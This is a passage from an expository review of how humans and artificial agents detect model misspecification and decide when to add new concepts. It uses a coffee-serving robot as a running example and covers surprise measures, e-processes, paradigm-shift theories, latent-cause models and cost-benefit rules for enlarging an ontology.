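Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025), in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, suggest that some of these participants may have been reasoning correctly from a different assumption. If a quantity drifts, a learner should correct by roughly the same fraction of each error, large or small. If it occasionally jumps, a large error suggests a jump, and the learner should discard most of the old estimate. More noise produces more large errors, so even an ideal Bayesian reasoner who expects jumps can have a higher average learning rate in noisy conditions. Pulcu and Browning had not told their participants how the amounts would change.

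Foucault and colleagues did explain the structure of their task, in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants chose a wide or narrow paddle and positioned it to catch beams. They responded much more strongly to large errors when the average direction jumped than when it drifted. In the experiment with jumps, they kept a wide paddle for about 9.6 observations after the noise increased but for only 2.3 after the average jumped, so they could tell the two kinds of change apart.

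In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and again found that, on average, learning rates rose with drift and fell with noise. They classified 526 people as responding correctly to both, 349 as mistaking noise for change and 315 as mistaking change for noise. More than half of the sample fell into none of these groups. Compared with people who mistook change for noise, those who mistook noise for change had more symptoms of anxiety and depression and fewer of gambling and other addictive behaviour. The link between anxiety and misjudging noise is fragile, because across the whole sample the response to noise was unrelated to either set of symptoms.

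A second experiment, with 723 people, found the same average pattern when outcomes were yes-or-no. *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* had also reported this result. Yes-or-no outcomes are closer to the coffee robot's situation, since the robot sees only refusals and acceptances.

In the bird task, the instructions supplied the ontology by telling participants that the bird moved and the wind blew. Participants only had to work out how much. Pulcu and Browning's participants knew less and handled noise worse, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the instructions alone. None of these experiments required anyone to think of a new variable, and Foucault and colleagues leave open how people discover the structure of a task without being told.

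### When the learner can add a context

Tracking drift with a single estimate is inefficient when old conditions return. Suppose a guest who likes much cooler coffee than the owner does visits every few weeks. A robot with one drifting estimate has to relearn the guest's preference at each visit and the owner's afterwards. It would do better to keep two estimates and work out which one applies. Latent-cause models describe learning this way. They assume that hidden causes produce the observations, each cause has its own regularities, and a new cause may appear at any time.

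*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian et al., 2025) explains the idea with an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light. An experimenter then presents the light without the shock, a procedure called extinction. The animal could lower its old expectation, or it could infer a new cause under which the light is harmless. It can also do some of each. If it gives the old cause a probability of 0.8 and the new one 0.2, it revises its expectations under both in those proportions.

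These models do not necessarily estimate the noise too. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* describes a version that uses the Chinese restaurant process as its prior for new causes, but the modeller fixes the variance of the observations beforehand. As with the sip temperatures, a different variance can change whether the model infers a new cause.

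The main evidence for separate causes is that fear often returns after extinction. It can return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), in a different place, or after a shock without the light. If extinction had overwritten the old expectation, the fear would not return. In a latent-cause model, the expectation survives unchanged under the old cause and affects behaviour again when that cause becomes probable.

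The theory also predicts that the speed of the change matters. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that fear did not return when experimenters made the shocks gradually rarer, but did return after ordinary extinction and after a control procedure in which the shocks became gradually more frequent. An abrupt change produces errors large enough to suggest a new cause, whereas a gradual one lets the animal keep revising the old memory. An agent that adds categories by the same rule could therefore miss a new situation that develops gradually.

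*The computational nature of memory modification* describes an older theory of how fear can return without a second cause. In this theory, a stimulus consists of many elements that vary randomly over time. Extinction changes the response only to the elements present at the time, so the fear can return when the others reappear. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, reports a form of extinction that erases a memory, which latent-cause models do not explain.

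### The COIN model

*Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) applies the same idea to movement. Its COIN model, short for "contextual inference", allows for an unlimited number of contexts, such as cups of different weights, each with its own memory of the force required. Before a movement, the model uses past experience and any visible cue to calculate the probability of each known context and of a new one. It then averages their predictions, weighted by probability. Feedback from the movement changes the probabilities, and the model updates each memory in proportion to the new probability of its context. If the probability of a new context is high, the model adds a memory.

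In this model, a change in the probabilities alone can change behaviour by bringing an old memory back into use. Heald and colleagues call this "apparent learning" and reserve "proper learning" for creating or changing memories.

To separate the two, they asked people to reach for a target while holding a robotic arm. The arm pushed the hand to one side for many trials, then briefly to the other side, which cancelled most of the adaptation. In the final phase, the arm kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard people pushed against it. A group of eight participants started to resist the first force again, although it was no longer there. An older model with two memories, one fast and one slow, also predicts this recovery, because the fast memory of the second force fades before the slow memory of the first.

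For another eight participants, the arm applied the first force again on two early trials of the final phase. The older model predicts a recovery that quickly fades. COIN predicts a strong and lasting one, because two trials are enough for the learner to identify a context it already knows. The recovery lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted six of the eight people in each group better than the older model did, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters.

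Sixteen people is a small sample, and other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (February 2026) attributes the first kind of recovery to fast and slow processes and the second to a separate system that issues commands in advance.

Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, removed the part of COIN that adds contexts and assumed that people already knew how many there were. The reduced model still reproduced the quick recall of earlier adaptations, the interference between opposite forces, and behaviour when the arm suppresses errors. These effects therefore support switching between known contexts, but they are not evidence of how people acquire a new one. The contrast between abrupt and gradual changes in force is better evidence for that. COIN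 creates a new memory when a force appears suddenly but not when it builds up slowly, which would explain why people take longer to lose an adaptation they acquired gradually.

### Tracking the evening without a clock

The coffee robot could have any of these abilities and still have no concept of evening. Suppose it has no clock and assumes that the refusal rate drifts. Its conclusions from the 12 evening deliveries and the 28 earlier ones depend on their order. If it brings one evening cup a day for 12 days, each likely refusal falls between likely acceptances. Over a long record of this kind, the correlation between successive outcomes is about −0.17. Drift can produce only positive correlations, so the robot would attribute all the variation to noise. If it brings three cups in a row on each of four evenings, the correlation is about +0.21. The robot would then infer that the owner's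 preferences are volatile, raise its learning rate, and expect too many refusals the next morning.

A robot that can add contexts would do better with the second schedule. After a refusal or two, it could return to a stored "refusing" context, and it would not have to relearn the owner's usual preference the next day. It would still bring the first unwanted cup every evening, because nothing signals the change before the owner refuses that cup. If deliveries always came in the same order, it could learn the sequence of contexts and use it to predict the evening, but an irregular schedule would make this unreliable.

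COIN can also use a cue to predict the context before acting, so if a robot's designer had included a clock reading among the cues, the robot could learn to hold back the first cup. Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring the World* that the brain's mature models of the world have much more structure than typical accounts of how the brain learns them.

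## Tests that run as observations arrive

A robot that serves coffee every day has no natural moment to stop and test its model. It could run a test after each delivery, but an ordinary statistical test controls the risk of a false alarm only for a single look at the data. If a test that wrongly rejects a correct model 5 percent of the time is repeated after each of 100 normally distributed readings, the chance that it rejects the model at some point is about 37 percent. That chance approaches certainty as the checks continue indefinitely. Polson and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in programs that monitor patients' risk scores, because someone may stop, audit or update them at any time.

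### Triggers that use one observation at a time

The simplest trigger fires whenever the surprise of a single observation exceeds a threshold. No threshold makes it useful in the coffee example, where a refusal gives 2 bits of surprise and an acceptance gives 0.415. With a threshold between those values, the trigger fires at every refusal, and with a threshold above 2 bits it never fires.

A refinement is to ask how surprising an outcome is by the standards of the model's own predictions. De los Riscos and Corbacho (2024), in *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, use the score

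$$C=\frac{\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|}{\sqrt V},$$

where $H$ is the average surprise that the model expects and $V$ is the variance of that surprise. They treat a score above about 1.96 as significant at the 5 percent level. For a yes-or-no outcome to which the model gives a probability $p$ below one half, the score is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A refusal therefore scores 1.73 if the robot expects refusals 25 percent of the time, and 2 if it expects them 20 percent of the time. The robot would ignore every refusal from one owner and react to every refusal from a slightly more agreeable one. The threshold of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of many surprises far better than it describes a single one.

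Bayesian surprise, by contrast, shrinks as the agent's beliefs stabilize. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior over refusal rates and the owner refuses a quarter of its deliveries.

| Deliveries so far | Surprise at the next refusal, in bits | Bayesian surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 1.93 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 2.00 | 0.0005 |

The last column shrinks whether or not the refusals follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues describe a correction called Bayes factor surprise, which divides the probability an untrained learner would have given the observation by the probability the trained agent gave it. After 40 deliveries the ratio for a refusal is about 1.9, and it does not shrink. But it is the same at nine in the evening as at nine in the morning, so it cannot reveal the pattern either. Wang and colleagues object that all these measures score each observation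 separately and do not track how learning accumulates.

Their own proposal, mutual information surprise, follows the relation between inputs and outcomes over many observations. The mutual information between an input $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$I(x;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x),$$

the average number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Mutual information surprise measures how new observations change the estimate of this quantity. If the robot records whether each delivery took place in the evening, the estimate after 40 deliveries is 0.276 bits. An irrelevant yes-or-no variable would also give a positive estimate, about 0.018 bits on average, so the robot must know how much change to expect by chance. Wang and colleagues derive a sequence of tests for this. In their simulations, which include mapping pollution as it changes, a system that used the measure to adjust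 its sampling predicted more accurately than systems that used the older kinds of surprise. The measure still requires someone to have listed time of day among the inputs.

### Betting against the current model

Another way to accumulate evidence is to imagine a bettor who thinks the robot's model is wrong. Before each delivery, the model gives every outcome $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and the bettor chooses different probabilities $q(x)$. When the outcome arrives, the bettor's money is multiplied by $q(x)/p(x)$. Starting from a stake of 1, the bettor has, after $t$ deliveries,

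$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{q(x_s)}{p(x_s)} .$$

If the model is right, the bets are fair. The expected multiplier is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_x q(x)=1,$$

so no choice of $q$ lets the bettor expect a profit. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale, and statisticians call this one a test martingale. An e-process, in the definition that Polson and colleagues use, is slightly more general. It can never be negative, starts with an expected value of at most 1, and may be expected to fall but never to rise.

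The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the model is right,

$$P\Big(\sup_{t}E_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha\Big)\le\alpha .$$

The chance that the stake ever grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, however long the betting continues. Suppose the bettor starts with a stake of 1 and plans to stop on reaching 20. Because the bets are fair, the expected final stake cannot exceed 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5 percent, those cases alone would raise the expected final stake above 1. With a threshold of 20, the robot can check after every delivery and keep its total risk of a false alarm at or below 5 percent.

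Suppose the robot's model predicts a fixed refusal rate of 0.25, and the bettor decides in advance on 0.6 for evenings and 0.1 for the rest of the day. Each outcome then multiplies the stake as follows:

| | Owner refuses | Owner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 | 0.4/0.75 = 0.533 |
| Earlier in the day | 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 | 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 |

Over the 40 deliveries the stake becomes $2.4^8\times0.533^4\times0.4^2\times1.2^{26}$, or about 1,631 times its original size. The rate of 0.25 fits the finished record better than any other single rate, so the bettor would have won even more against any other rate. The result is therefore evidence against every version of the single-rate model. The robot learns that its model is wrong, but whether it should add a variable also depends on the resources the variable would require and the decisions it would improve.

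A bettor who does not know which distinction matters can split the stake among several. Polson and colleagues prove that a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process, so Ville's inequality still applies to the combined bet. Even if every other bet loses everything, the bettor keeps the proceeds of the bet on "evening".

| Distinctions sharing the stake | Guaranteed final stake | Deliveries needed to reach 20 |
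|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,631 | about 16 |
| 64 | 25 | about 39 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | about 54 |

The last column is calculated as if the stake grew steadily at its average rate over the record. Dividing the stake among the candidates has the same effect as counting the bits needed to name a distinction, and the decision again changes between 64 and 1,024 candidates.

These figures also depend on the bettor guessing well. The bettor's 0.6 and 0.1 are close to the rates in the record, two in three and one in fourteen. A bettor with no such guess could start from uniform priors and learn both rates along the way, predicting each outcome from the earlier ones, but would finish with only 83 times the stake. That passes the threshold of 20 for a single distinction. With 64 distinctions, it guarantees only 1.3 times the stake, and reaching 20 would take about 17 more deliveries in the same proportions.

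The Bayes factor of 493 for the same record is larger than 83 because it averages the robot's model over all refusal rates instead of using the best one. The averaging also weakens its protection against false alarms, which holds on average over those rates but may fail for a particular one. Normalised maximum likelihood codes generally provide no such protection. Polson and colleagues show that the normalising sum in these codes depends on the total number of observations, which a bettor doesn't know if they may stop at any time. Codes that predict each observation from the previous ones do yield valid bets.

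### When the pattern starts late

A bettor loses money as long as the model is right. Suppose the owner refuses a quarter of all cups at random for the first 100 deliveries, then starts avoiding coffee in the evening. The stake has typically fallen below a millionth of its original size when the change happens. It then takes about 92 more deliveries to reach 20 times its original size, compared with 16 if the owner had avoided evening coffee from the start.

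The bettor can limit this delay by dividing the stake among possible starting dates and leaving each part untouched until its date arrives. With 128 starting dates, the part that begins with the new habit needs about 42 deliveries to detect it. If the habit had been present from the start, however, the robot would have detected it sooner with an undivided stake.

Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They call a method diligent if its errors stay bounded when the correct model changes, and show that no diligent method can also be statistically consistent. Roughly, if a method's confidence keeps growing as data accumulate, reversing its conclusion takes more and more data. Their main example of a damaging failure is the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery in 1992. Fishery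 scientists could not count the fish directly, so they inferred the population's size from catches and assumed that the relationship between the two had not changed. The population has since fallen below 1 percent of its original size.

### Agents that sometimes abandon Bayes' rule

Once a test rejects the model, the robot needs new beliefs, which it cannot get by applying Bayes' rule to the old model. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010), an economics paper, describes an agent that has a prior over priors, which works like a ranking of possible theories by plausibility. The agent adopts the most plausible theory. If that theory gave the news that arrives a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it returns to the prior over priors, updates that, and adopts whichever theory is now most plausible. Ortoleva's example is an investor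 who questions an economic model after a financial crisis to which the model assigned a very low probability.

When the news is a long record, every possible version of it can have a probability below the threshold. If the owner refuses one cup in four at random, even the most probable record of 40 deliveries, in which the owner accepts them all, has a probability of 1 in 100,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, the robot would reconsider its theory whatever the owner did. The general objection, which Weinstein (2010) makes in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, is that it may be certain that some event with a probability below $\varepsilon$ will occur.

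However, reconsidering need not do harm. Suppose the prior over priors gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a fixed rate of 0.25 over the bettor's two rates. After the actual record, the odds are about 181 to 1 in favor of the two rates. If 3 of the 12 evening cups and 7 of the 28 others had come back, the robot would reconsider and keep its old theory. The choice then depends entirely on the prior over priors, and the robot can adopt only theories that already had some weight in that prior.

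Weinstein is concerned with an agent that does not have the full list. Suppose someone expects a coin to have a fixed but unknown bias, then sees heads and tails alternate perfectly. Using Bayes' rule, this person would conclude that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Including every possible pattern in the prior would avoid the mistake, but Weinstein compares this to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move.

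The standard argument against changing one's beliefs in any other way is that it exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein shows that the guaranteed loss is small if such changes are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the probability, according to the agent's initial beliefs, that it will ever change its model in a way that violates Bayes' rule, and let $L$ be the most it can lose on bets made after a change. Then

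$$\text{guaranteed loss}\le\alpha L .$$

The proof evaluates all the bets using the agent's initial beliefs. Bets accepted before any change have an expected value of at least zero. A change occurs with probability $\alpha$, and the bets accepted after it lose at most $L$ in total, so the expected total is at least $-\alpha L$. A guaranteed loss cannot exceed the expected loss, so it is at most $\alpha L$. For example, if an agent has a 5 percent chance of changing its model and can lose at most $100 afterwards, any guaranteed loss is at most $5.

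Ville's inequality can supply the $\alpha$ in this bound. Suppose a robot is certain that the refusal rate is 0.25 and replaces its model only when a bettor's stake reaches 20. Under the robot's own beliefs, the probability that it ever replaces the model is at most 5 percent. The bound on losses covers only those from inconsistency, not those from acting on a bad new model.

Weinstein also explains how an agent can control $\alpha$ when it thinks of new concepts during the test. When it suspects a pattern, it should specify which future observations would make it switch, while they are still improbable under the current model. For each plan, it calculates the probability of switching under the current model at the time it makes the plan. These probabilities must add up to no more than $\alpha$ along any possible history. Suppose the robot thinks of "evening" only after the 40th delivery.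 It could decide to switch if the owner refuses at least 7 of the next 12 evening cups, not counting the 8 refusals that suggested the idea. At a refusal rate of 0.25, this has a probability of 1.4 percent, which leaves 3.6 percent for later suspicions. If the owner really refuses two in three evening cups, the robot will switch 82 percent of the time.

### Wrong models that never fail a test

All these tests treat the robot as an observer, but its observations depend on its actions. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that chooses actions using one model while comparing it with a competing model. The agent switches to the competitor when the Bayes factor in the competitor's favour exceeds a threshold greater than 1, and it can switch back by the same rule. A model persists if the agent has a positive probability of eventually settling on it for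 good.

Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible competitor, including the truth, exactly when it meets two conditions. It must correctly predict the results of the actions it recommends, and an agent who used only that model must have some chance of eventually taking only those actions. The proof uses Ville's inequality to show that while a model predicts almost perfectly, any competitor has little chance of ever gaining a large advantage over it.

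In one of Ba's examples, a worker's output is the sum of effort and ability, multiplied by the return to effort, plus random noise. The worker's ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but the worker is convinced that their ability is 3. When output disappoints, the worker concludes that the return is only 1 and reduces effort from 2, the efficient level, to 1. The wrong model now predicts an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4, which matches the true average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. Even if a colleague suggested the correct model, the data would never favour it at this level of effort. After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker earns an average of 3.5 per period, instead of the 4 that efficient effort would earn.

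The coffee robot could trap itself in the same way after adding a spurious concept. Suppose it decides, after a few unlucky deliveries, that the owner dislikes coffee on rainy days, and stops bringing it when it rains. Its forecasts for the remaining deliveries stay accurate, so no bet on those deliveries can expose the mistake. The robot would have to bring a few cups in the rain to discover it.

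The agent's initial beliefs also matter. Ba shows that a wrong model can persist against every competitor only if the agent's prior within that model gives the self-fulfilling settings a weight of at least 1 divided by the switching threshold. That minimum is 5 percent at a threshold of 20 and 50 percent at a threshold of 2. Someone who wants to correct such an agent should therefore propose the better model early. A later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

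If the agent may compare its model with any number of competitors, even the true model can fail to persist, because some competitor will fit the noise. Ba's results carry over if the number of competitors is limited and the threshold is high enough for that number.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) considers an agent that hedges against the possibility that all its models are wrong, without switching models. The agent hedges less when its models have explained past observations well. It can become cautious before anyone has proposed an alternative model.

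### A robot that adds a hidden variable

De los Riscos and Corbacho built their surprise score into a simulated robot that had learned to approach a target in an open space. They then put a fence in its way. The robot could see the target through the fence's 0.5-unit gaps but, at 0.75 units wide, could not fit through them. The setup follows earlier experiments in which frogs tried to push through a similar fence to reach their prey and eventually learned to go around it.

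The robot suspects a missing variable when an outcome is both surprising and worse than it expected. It then tests which of its observations were surprising. At the fence, these were touch, which unexpectedly registered contact, and the distance to the target, which did not shrink after a step forward. The robot adds a hidden yes-or-no variable that depends on the current values of those observations and influences their next values. Finally, it estimates the new probabilities by alternating between guessing when the hidden variable was active and refitting the model to those guesses.

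Before the change, the robot assigned a probability of 0.33 to still touching the fence one step after touching it. After the change, it assigned 0.70 when the hidden variable was active and 0.33 otherwise. It began taking shorter steps forward and moving sideways around the fence, and its surprise at touch and distance fell. Once past the fence, it behaved much as before.

This is a single demonstration in favourable conditions. The simulated sensors made no errors, so an unexpected contact almost had to mean that something was missing from the model. De los Riscos and Corbacho also decided in advance that there would be one hidden variable with two values, and how it would connect to the others. They acknowledge that badly estimated probabilities can produce the same surprises. When they began working with a more realistic robot, they found that noisy sensors could cause surprises even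 when no variable was missing.

### EvoBelief

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that uses surprise only to suggest a hypothesis and requires further evidence before acting on it. The system adds a store of rules to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Each rule gives the observable result of an action under a particular condition. The system proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts its prediction or when missing information would affect its next decision. In most of the tests, a rule can guide decisions only after it has succeeded with at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes. Counterexamples can lead the system to narrow, suspend or retire a rule.

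In a simulated household, the agent learned a rule that it could cool an object only while standing at the open fridge. It formed the rule during a task with bread, and a task with lettuce two tasks later supported it. When the agent next had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished in 10 decisions. The same system without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, never recovered, and ran out of time after 50 decisions.

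| Test | With learned rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 43% |
| Household tasks, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 45% |
| Locked-door puzzles after a hidden change, easier version | 78% | 50% |
| The same, but the target box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 95% | 0% |
| The same, but the door must be unlocked and then opened with empty hands | 82% | 0% |

In the locked-door puzzles, the key that opens the door changes without warning halfway through a series of 40 episodes. After the old rule failed, EvoBelief retired it, experimented with other keys and adopted a new rule. In a variant that could not run experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and the system succeeded only as often as the one without rules. This fits Ba's analysis, in which an agent that never tests its alternatives can keep a wrong model indefinitely.

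EvoBelief also discovered numerical laws in a simulated reactor laboratory. It had to work out how a measurable property of a crystal determined the reactor's resonance frequency, then predict the frequency for a crystal it had not tried. It completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while none of the three comparison systems completed any. It also completed more tasks about plant nutrients than the other systems did, but its lead over the best of them could have been due to chance.

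The designers supplied the format of the rules and the code that converts observations into that format, so EvoBelief can add rules more freely than it can add new kinds of description. It also requires two successes, which suits environments where the same action nearly always has the same result. If an owner refused one cup in four at random, two refusals involving blue mugs would soon occur by chance. Wang, Yuan and colleagues accept that environments with random effects would need statistical tests instead of these counts.

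## When enlarging is worth its cost

By the 40th delivery, the bet on evenings had multiplied its stake by 1,631, which is strong evidence against the robot's single-rate model. Yet if the robot moves to another household tomorrow, it gains nothing by adding a variable for time of day. Finding, storing and using a new concept takes computation, which is worthwhile only if the concept improves later predictions enough. Li and colleagues, who built the artificial world of sixteen numbered positions, therefore treat enlarging an ontology as a trade-off between computation and better predictions. The right decision depends on the evidence, how much computation the concept requires and how long the agent will use it.

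### The one-step rule

Suppose an agent must either enlarge its ontology now or never do so. Let $p$ be the probability that it needs the larger family of hypotheses, and $H$ the number of predictions it still has to make. If it needs the larger family and does without, each prediction is worse by $\Delta$ on average. If it enlarges needlessly, each prediction is worse by $\delta$, because the agent is hedging against possibilities that don't arise. Enlarging therefore gains $\Delta$ per prediction with probability $p$ and loses $\delta$ with probability $1-p$. After subtracting the price $c$, it is worth

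$$H\{p\Delta-(1-p)\delta\}-c,$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{c/H+\delta}{\Delta+\delta}.$$

The price and the horizon matter only through $c/H$, the price per remaining prediction.

To apply the rule, the robot must measure computation and prediction in the same units. Suppose its designer thinks tracking time of day is worth the extra computing if it removes at least 10 bits of surprise in total, so $c=10$. If the pattern in the record is real, tracking time of day removes 0.276 bits per delivery. If it isn't, estimating an unnecessary second rate from about 40 deliveries adds roughly 0.02 bits per delivery. The probability $p$ depends, as before, on how many variables the robot might have tried.

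| Candidate variables | Odds that "evening" matters | Value with 20 deliveries left | Value with 200 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.7 to 1 for | −5.2 bits | +38.4 bits |
| 1,024 | about 2 to 1 against | −8.5 bits | +5.2 bits |

With 20 deliveries left, the required probability is 1.76, so the robot should not add the concept even if it is certain that the owner avoids coffee in the evening. With 200 left, the required probability is 0.24, and the robot should add the concept even though it thinks the pattern is probably a coincidence.

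An agent that weights both the smaller and larger families of hypotheses by their probabilities never expects including the larger one to make its predictions worse. If enlarging its ontology took no extra resources, it should therefore always use every hypothesis available, as Solomonoff's ideal learner does.

### One record, several best actions

The one-step rule leaves out two options: storing an exception and waiting. Li and colleagues include both in their artificial world, the Structural Revision Environment. In a typical run the learner makes 40 predictions. Chance alone causes the failures in 40 percent of runs, permanent exceptions contribute in 20 percent, a moved threshold in 15 percent and an interval rule in 25 percent. The learner never finds out which kind of run it is in. There are only 7,352 possible hidden states, so Li and colleagues could calculate the exact probability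 of each and use these to evaluate every action.

The learner can keep its current model, which already allows the threshold to move once. For a small penalty, it can store an exception for one position and predict labels there only from past labels at that position. For a larger penalty, it can switch to a model that also includes the intervals. Or it can wait for the next label, knowing in advance which position the label will come from. Its score in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the observed labels, minus any penalties.

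In the history described earlier, both odd labels are at position 15, and position 16 is still unseen. Given that history, an interval rule is more than three times as probable as an exception. Suppose 30 predictions remain, the next label will come from position 16, and the penalties are 4 nats for enlarging, 0.5 for an exception and 0.1 for waiting.

| Action | Expected score, in nats |
|---|---|
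| Keep the current model | −15.62 |
| Enlarge now | −13.32 |
| Store an exception at 15 | −12.86 |
| Wait for the label at 16 | −12.53 |

Waiting is best, and storing an exception is better than enlarging even though the exception is the less probable explanation. If the next label will come from position 2 instead, the learner should enlarge at once. If it will come from position 16, raising the penalty for enlarging from 0.5 to 16 nats changes the best action from enlarging to waiting and then to storing an exception. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 40 predictions changes the best action from storing an exception to waiting. The record is the same in all these cases, so a rule based only on the record would choose the same action in each.

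When the penalty for enlarging is low, the best policy often enlarges even if chance is the only cause of failure. At a penalty of 0.0125 nats per remaining prediction, it did so in 98 percent of such runs, usually at the first step. At 0.1 nats the share was 7 percent, and at 0.4 it was zero. Li and colleagues therefore don't count an enlargement as a mistake just because the old family turned out to contain the truth.

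### When an exception is enough

A rule takes fewer bits than a list of exceptions once there are several anomalies, but its practical advantage lies mainly in the positions it covers and the exceptions do not. Let $n$ be the number of those positions, and $g$ the average loss per prediction that each one causes if the agent has only exceptions. This loss is larger if the position comes up often. With $c_E$ as the price of enlarging and $c_P$ as the price of an exception, enlarging is better when

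$$n\,g\,H>c_E-c_P .$$

Suppose the owner keeps refusing coffee in the conservatory and the garage. The robot can store an exception for each room, or it can add the concept "unheated room", which also covers the attic and the cellar, where it has never served coffee. If the attic and the cellar each get one delivery in 40, and the concept saves 2 bits each time by preventing a wrong forecast, it saves an average of 0.1 bits per delivery. Over 100 deliveries, the concept is worth adding if storing it takes less than 10 bits more than storing the exceptions. If the house has no other unheated rooms, the exceptions predict just as well as the concept, however many more cups the owner refuses in the conservatory and the garage.

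In the artificial world, a single anomaly that recurs at the top of the range makes an interval more probable than an exception. The largest penalty at which adding the interval is still best rises more slowly as anomalies accumulate. With two anomalous positions, enlarging was best when its penalty exceeded the alternative's by up to 0.20 nats per remaining prediction, and with five, by up to 0.56. More anomalies raised the limit because they implied a wider interval. When Li and colleagues used only two anomalies but placed them at the ends of an unseen region, the limit rose from 0.14 for a region of two positions to 0.68 for a region of five.

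They also solved two other worlds. The inequality predicted the boundary well in all three, with a median ratio of actual to predicted price of 0.98. In one of the new worlds, labels depend on yes-or-no features, and the type of rule determines how many cases it covers, so further anomalies make the rule more certain without extending it. For rules that combine two features with "and" or "or", no number of anomalies justified a price above about 0.4 to 0.5 nats per remaining prediction.

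The other new world uses numbers as labels, so deviations can be large or small. Li and colleagues arranged the same total deviation in three ways. A single large deviation that did not recur was the most surprising observation, but the best policy ignored it whatever the penalty for enlarging. The best policy stored an exception when the deviation recurred at one position, and enlarged the ontology when it was spread over positions with a common property.

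### What waiting buys

An agent should wait only if the next observation might change its decision. Let $v_a(Y)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after seeing the label $Y$. The value of seeing the label first is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a v_a(Y)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[v_a(Y)\big].$$

This is the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the information, and it is zero exactly when the same action would be best after every possible label. In the example, the label at position 16 is worth 0.43 nats, or 0.33 after subtracting the penalty for waiting. The label at position 2 is worth nothing, because all the competing explanations predict the same label there.

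Each further label from a position that could separate the explanations adds less. In a set of similar histories, the second added 0.045 nats on average and the third added 0.017. Waiting cannot settle some questions. For example, an interval rule that differs from a threshold only at position 16 makes the same predictions as the threshold with a permanent exception there. In such runs, the best policy enlarged the ontology 22 percent of the time and stored an exception in most of the others.

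The coffee robot can also make its next observation more informative by choosing when to deliver. If the two-rate model is right, each evening delivery adds about 0.55 bits of evidence for it on average, compared with 0.16 for one earlier in the day. A robot that is unsure whether to add "evening" should therefore bring a few more evening cups before deciding, if the owner doesn't mind much.

A delay therefore doesn't show that an agent is too reluctant to enlarge its ontology. Under the standard penalties, the best policy enlarged in 75 percent of runs with an interval rule, with a median delay of five observations after the first one that could reveal the rule.

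### Triggers and trained networks

An agent that uses a trigger such as an e-process enlarges its ontology when the evidence passes a fixed level. By the one-step rule, that level is right for only one ratio of the penalty for enlarging to the number of remaining predictions. Li and colleagues measured how much worse fixed levels perform than their best calculated policy over 120 combinations of penalties and horizons.

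| Policy | Average loss per run, in nats |
|---|---|
| Small Transformers | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Best policy that only counts anomalies | 0.24 |
| E-process, threshold adjusted to each price and horizon | 0.42 |
| E-process, one threshold throughout | 1.19 |
| Never enlarge or store an exception | 1.29 |
| Surprise at the last observation, one threshold | 2.31 |

An agent that enlarged whenever the last observation was surprising enough did worse than one that never changed its model.

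Transformers are the type of neural network behind language models. The small ones in the table were trained only on this task, some by imitating the reference policy and others from their own scores alone. Both kinds came close to that policy, so a network can learn the trade-off without being shown the right decisions. On a scale where 1 means giving the price its correct weight and 0 means ignoring it, they scored between 0.91 and 0.96. At prices outside their training range, they scored only 0.43 to 0.58, which suggests they learned the trade-off only for familiar prices. They also stored too few exceptions. In runs with permanent exceptions, the networks trained on scores alone stored one without enlarging 9 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the reference policy.

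### What language models did

Li and colleagues then described the same choice in words to 13 versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The models were given the record, the prices and the horizon, but they made practically the same choice whether or not the record pointed to an interval. Listing the failed predictions did not help.

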